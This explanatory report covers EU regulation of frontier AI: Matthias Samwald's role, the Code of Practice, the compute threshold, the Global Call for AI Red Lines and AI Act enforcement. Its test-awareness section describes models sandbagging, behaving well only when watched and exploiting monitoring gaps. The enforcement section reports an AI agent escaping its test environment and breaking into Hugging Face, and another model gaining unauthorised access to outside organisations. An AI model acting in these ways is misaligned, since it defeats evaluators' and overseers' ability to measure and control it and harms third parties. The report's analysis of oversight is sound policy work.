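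The compulsory list seems to have had some effect. In 2025 Papadatos found that Anthropic's safety policy did not cover manipulation and only partly covered cyber offence. That December Anthropic published a separate compliance framework that covers all four specified risks. It wrote the framework to comply with Californian law as well as other rules, so the Code was not the only influence.

### When tests stop measuring

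Samwald's group had documented how quickly models reach the top of a benchmark. Once they do, a risk assessment that relies on that benchmark will miss further progress and cannot show when models reach a higher tier. The chapter addresses this mainly by requiring "state-of-the-art" evaluations, a standard that changes as methods improve. A provider may have to redo its assessment if a better method appears or new evidence casts doubt on an old result.

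Saturated benchmarks could still let a riskier model use the exemption for similarly safe models. To qualify, a model must score no higher than an already assessed one on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities. If both models are near the maximum, their scores will be almost equal even when one is much more capable. To guard against this, the chapter requires a wide safety margin and rules out the exemption when the provider knows of other differences that materially increase the risk, but a provider that relies on the scores alone may never look for those differences.

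Test awareness is harder to deal with, because a better test may not help. A model that recognises an evaluation can underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well only while it believes someone is watching. Campos warned in 2025 that this could "drastically undermine the value of evaluations". By 2026 OpenAI had included the problem in its risk tiers. Even its lowest tier for loss of control includes models that, when prompted, can tell they are being evaluated, and that may subtly underperform when told to. Models in the second tier can find and exploit gaps in monitoring if they have an incentive. These definitions show that a leading developer treats test awareness as a practical problem for its assessments, though they don't establish how often any given model behaves this way.

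The chapter tells evaluators to use the best available techniques against sandbagging, to inspect what the model did as well as its score, and to record how the test differs from real conditions. Further training can often reveal a hidden skill, but it is less useful for measuring how a model tends to behave, because it may change that tendency. OpenAI treats the results of one-off capability tests as a minimum estimate of what a model can do. This is sensible for skills, but it offers no similar protection against a model that behaves better in tests than in real use.

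Evidence from ordinary use can fill part of this gap, because real work gives a model fewer cues that it is being tested. CADE reports that, at the July meeting, the AI Office presented ways to analyse such use to supplement the tests done before release. However, this analysis can reveal a dangerous tendency only after customers have started using the model.

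## Does he favour law, voluntary commitments or international limits?

Samwald has publicly supported all three. He helped write a voluntary code based on a binding law, he now advises the officials who enforce that law, and he signed an appeal for international limits on AI. His own statements on governance consist of about ten sentences in three university press releases, where he mostly argues that good rules help innovation. The detailed demands are in two joint texts: a statement by the nine chairs and vice-chairs of the Safety and Security Chapter, and the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

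### Three statements, 2024 to 2026

In November 2024, responding to the complaint that the EU regulates too much, Samwald told MedUni Vienna that "a practicable set of rules can create benefits for innovation and safety". He pointed to the US, where different states make different rules, and argued that one framework for the whole EU could lower the cost of developing AI and prevent risks more effectively.

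The point about cost is easy to follow, since a company would prepare one set of documents instead of many. But it supports making rules uniform, not making them strict, and a badly designed rule does more damage when it applies everywhere. He did not explain why uniformity would prevent more risks. One plausible reason is that companies could not move to the country with the weakest supervision. American states have continued to make their own rules. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, mentions separate measures in Texas, New York and California.

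By August 2025 the Code was finished. In a statement to MedUni Vienna (2025), Samwald said the rules created "the necessary foundation of trust" and were likely to become a basis for international agreements. He said his next challenge was "to massively accelerate the development of safe frontier AI" in Europe, whereas many people who worry about frontier AI want its development to slow down. He did not say what should happen if speed and safety conflicted.

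His third statement appeared in June 2026 in MedUni Vienna's *Matthias Samwald appointed to the EU AI Act’s scientific panel*. He said AI was starting to change science, the economy and government, and "our institutions are racing to keep up". He said independent experts would make sure that European rules were effective and "not just an added layer of bureaucracy". He also called trustworthy AI and capable AI two sides of the same coin.

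In all three statements he presents safety and innovation as supporting each other, but his emphasis changes. In 2024 he said Europe next needed a single set of rules, in 2025 faster development, and in 2026 expert help for regulators. Each message suited its occasion, so the shift in emphasis is weak evidence that he changed his mind.

The Scientific Panel helps the Commission and national authorities identify systemic risks and develop ways to evaluate models. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, it can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The panel cannot fine a company or order it to change a model, so the Commission decides how to respond. The panel had held its first meeting by early August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act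 rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Its advice is collective and does not necessarily reflect Samwald's own views.

### A voluntary code and a binding law

Signing the Code is optional and only the AI Act's duties are binding, so MedUni Vienna was wrong to say in its 2025 announcement that the Code contains "binding guidelines". The Code still differs from ordinary self-regulation, in which companies write their own rules and can drop them when they become inconvenient, because a company that drops the Code must still meet the Act's duties. The Code also influences companies that reject it. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way.

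Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the full Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta did not sign any part of the Code. The Safety and Security Chapter, which Samwald worked on, therefore has slightly wider support among the big developers than the rest of the Code.

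Companies have complained about the burden from the start. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) described the Commission's July 2025 guidelines as partly an attempt to answer these complaints. But some of the criticism concerns a different part of the Act. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo objects to the demands on "high-risk" systems, a category for particular uses of AI such as hiring. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted changes to the Act in the name of simplification, but Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the simplification "more cosmetic than real". The Code does not cover high-risk systems, so even a very good Code could not have resolved her objection.

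### What the chairs asked of the Commission

On the day the Code came out, its safety chairs and vice-chairs published a statement listing what the Commission still had to do. The statement, which appears in full on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, is blunter about the EU's weaknesses than anything Samwald has said alone.

| What the chairs wanted in July 2025 | Position by December 2026 |
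|---|---|
| Systemic-risk duties for only about 5 to 15 providers, with changes to the compute threshold if necessary | Review among the Commission's priorities for 2026; no commitment to a change as of April |
| Regular reviews of the chapter, for example every two years, and emergency updates in very rare cases | Unclear whether the Commission has set a schedule |
| A whistleblower channel at the AI Office | Open since November 2025 |
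| 100 staff in the AI safety unit and 200 in all to implement the Act | 38 in the safety team and 145 in the whole AI Office in July 2026 |
| A technical foresight unit | Unclear whether one exists, though the AI Office does some of this work |
| More work with other countries | EU seeking a global agreement through the G7, G20 and UN |

The chairs wanted a fixed review schedule so that providers could plan ahead. The reviews would be lighter than the original nine months of drafting, and the AI Office would give guidance between them. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised an internal note in which the Commission gave codes of practice low priority for 2026. That does not rule out a review on the chairs' timetable, since two years from publication would be July 2027.

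The whistleblower channel is the clearest success. Pingen (2026) explains in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* that employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can report suspected breaches anonymously and in any official EU language. The chairs had also asked for the rights that national channels offer, such as deadlines for a reply and clear rules on trade secrets. According to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, the law would protect people who used the channel from retaliation by their employer only from August 2026, so they lacked this basic protection for the first eight months.

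The AI Office's safety team is well short of the 100 people the chairs wanted. They wanted the Office to recruit as the UK's AI Security Institute does, with its own headhunters, trips to California, much higher pay and faster hiring. Soares reports that the Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety team, it would have 76 people.

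The chairs wanted a foresight unit because staff at the AI Office were always working to urgent deadlines, and it was "nobody's job" to follow the newest developments. The office now does at least some of this work. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, in November 2026 it presented an overview of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's Advisory Forum, where companies and civil society are represented.

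### How many models should the strictest rules cover?

The reason for the request about the compute threshold is that the threshold is fixed at 10^25 operations, while developers use more computation every year. The chairs had written their rules for a handful of large companies, but they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, many of them far from the frontier.

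By December 2026 the leading models took roughly 10^27 operations to train, according to David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The arithmetic is simple:

10^25 / 10^27 = 1/100

A model trained with just over one percent of the leaders' computation would therefore fall under the EU's presumption. Sacks was criticising a proposal to use the same threshold in American law. He argued that this would impose costs on smaller developers and could give rich laboratories an advantage.

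The chairs suggested that the Commission could raise the threshold, give providers a quick way to contest the presumption, or add measures of what a model can do. It could also announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks at the frontier of capability. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, but mainly to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, another of the chapter's chairs, supported a revision and a way to rebut the presumption.

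A dangerous model could fall below a higher threshold, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation. The Commission can also designate models individually, according to its guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduced. But it has to notice those models first, and an alert from Samwald's panel is one way it could do so.

The Commission can change the threshold without reopening the Act. It put a review on its agenda for 2026 but had not committed to a change by April, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, saw this as an early test of whether the EU could keep up with the market. It is unclear whether the Commission has decided since. Until it changes the threshold or narrows its enforcement, a small safety team must handle a growing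 number of models that the chairs never meant the chapter to cover.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025 two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly. They use "red line" to mean a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton. The call's *Individual Signatories* lists Samwald among the initial signatories and mentions his work on the Code. Ziosi and Zacherl, the vice-chairs of his working group, also signed.

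The text's signatories warn that some AI systems have already behaved deceptively while companies give them more autonomy, and that many experts expect "meaningful human control" to become increasingly difficult. They want to "build upon and enforce" companies' voluntary commitments so that all developers of advanced AI are accountable to "shared thresholds". They urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

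A shared red line would go further than the Code, because it would stop each provider from setting its own risk tiers and would apply outside Europe too. Samwald's signature is therefore good evidence that he wants enforceable international limits in addition to European rules. It does not show his reasons, or which red lines he would choose, because the text names none. The organisers give examples, such as bans on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI and on systems that can copy themselves without permission, but they say their explanations may not reflect every signatory's views.

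Red lines are hard to define and harder to verify. According to the article on the OECD's site, self-replication involves identifiable actions, while "power-seeking" is much vaguer. A model that asks for more computing time may be seeking power or just trying to finish its task. Developers would also have to prove in advance that their systems will stay within the limits, and the article concedes that they probably could not do this for many current language models. Strict red lines might keep these models off the market until developers found a safer design. Supporters accept this and compare it to nuclear power, where an operator must show that a plant is safe before running it.

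The organisers point to the Chemical Weapons Convention as proof that rival states can agree on bans and verify compliance. Its inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The comparison gives more reason for optimism about diplomacy than about inspection, because a model is a set of files that somebody can copy in secret. For enforcement, the organisers suggest a treaty, national laws to implement it, and a technical body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

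With less than a month left, governments have no such agreement and will almost certainly miss the deadline. The organisers' plan for the end of 2026 was more modest than the text of the call. They aimed for a UN resolution or a joint statement by willing states that would open the way to negotiations. The nearest thing so far is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a Finnish-Norwegian appeal of 21 September. When it appeared, 22 leaders from 20 countries supported it, according to the President's Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The leaders want compulsory testing, shared reporting of incidents and possibly a UN-backed institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

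The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) noted that the United States and China had not joined. An agreement without them would exclude the countries where most frontier developers are based. The EU supports the appeal, but President Trump has dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax", according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. After Trump's party lost control of Congress in November, Brussels renewed its push for a global pact, which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said would take time.

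### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, gain access to models for testing and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

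The powers came just after a serious incident in July, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The company's researchers had called loss of control speculative in 2024. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations over the summer.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than thirty providers received them, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. Some questions were about safety and others about copyright. In September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that he also said the Commission could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases.

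In October the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, spoke publicly about the requests, which covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on a Euronews report, the AI Office had found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed were insufficient. By late November the office had also asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, what the companies had changed, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

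Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and OpenAI's agent escaped from a test. But both companies signed the Code, whose commitments also cover a model's development. It is unclear whether the Commission can hold them to those commitments where the Act may not apply.

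Some critics think enforcement is too timid. Axel Voss, a conservative German member of the European Parliament, told Politico that it was "not on the level" he would like. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI wants the AI Office to focus on the few providers with the most capable models, which is close to the chairs' assumption of 5 to 15 providers. She told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

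In an open letter that Uuk summarised in November, civil society groups and researchers asked EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those reports, for example on test results and computation used. This would require more of the technical staff the chairs had asked for.
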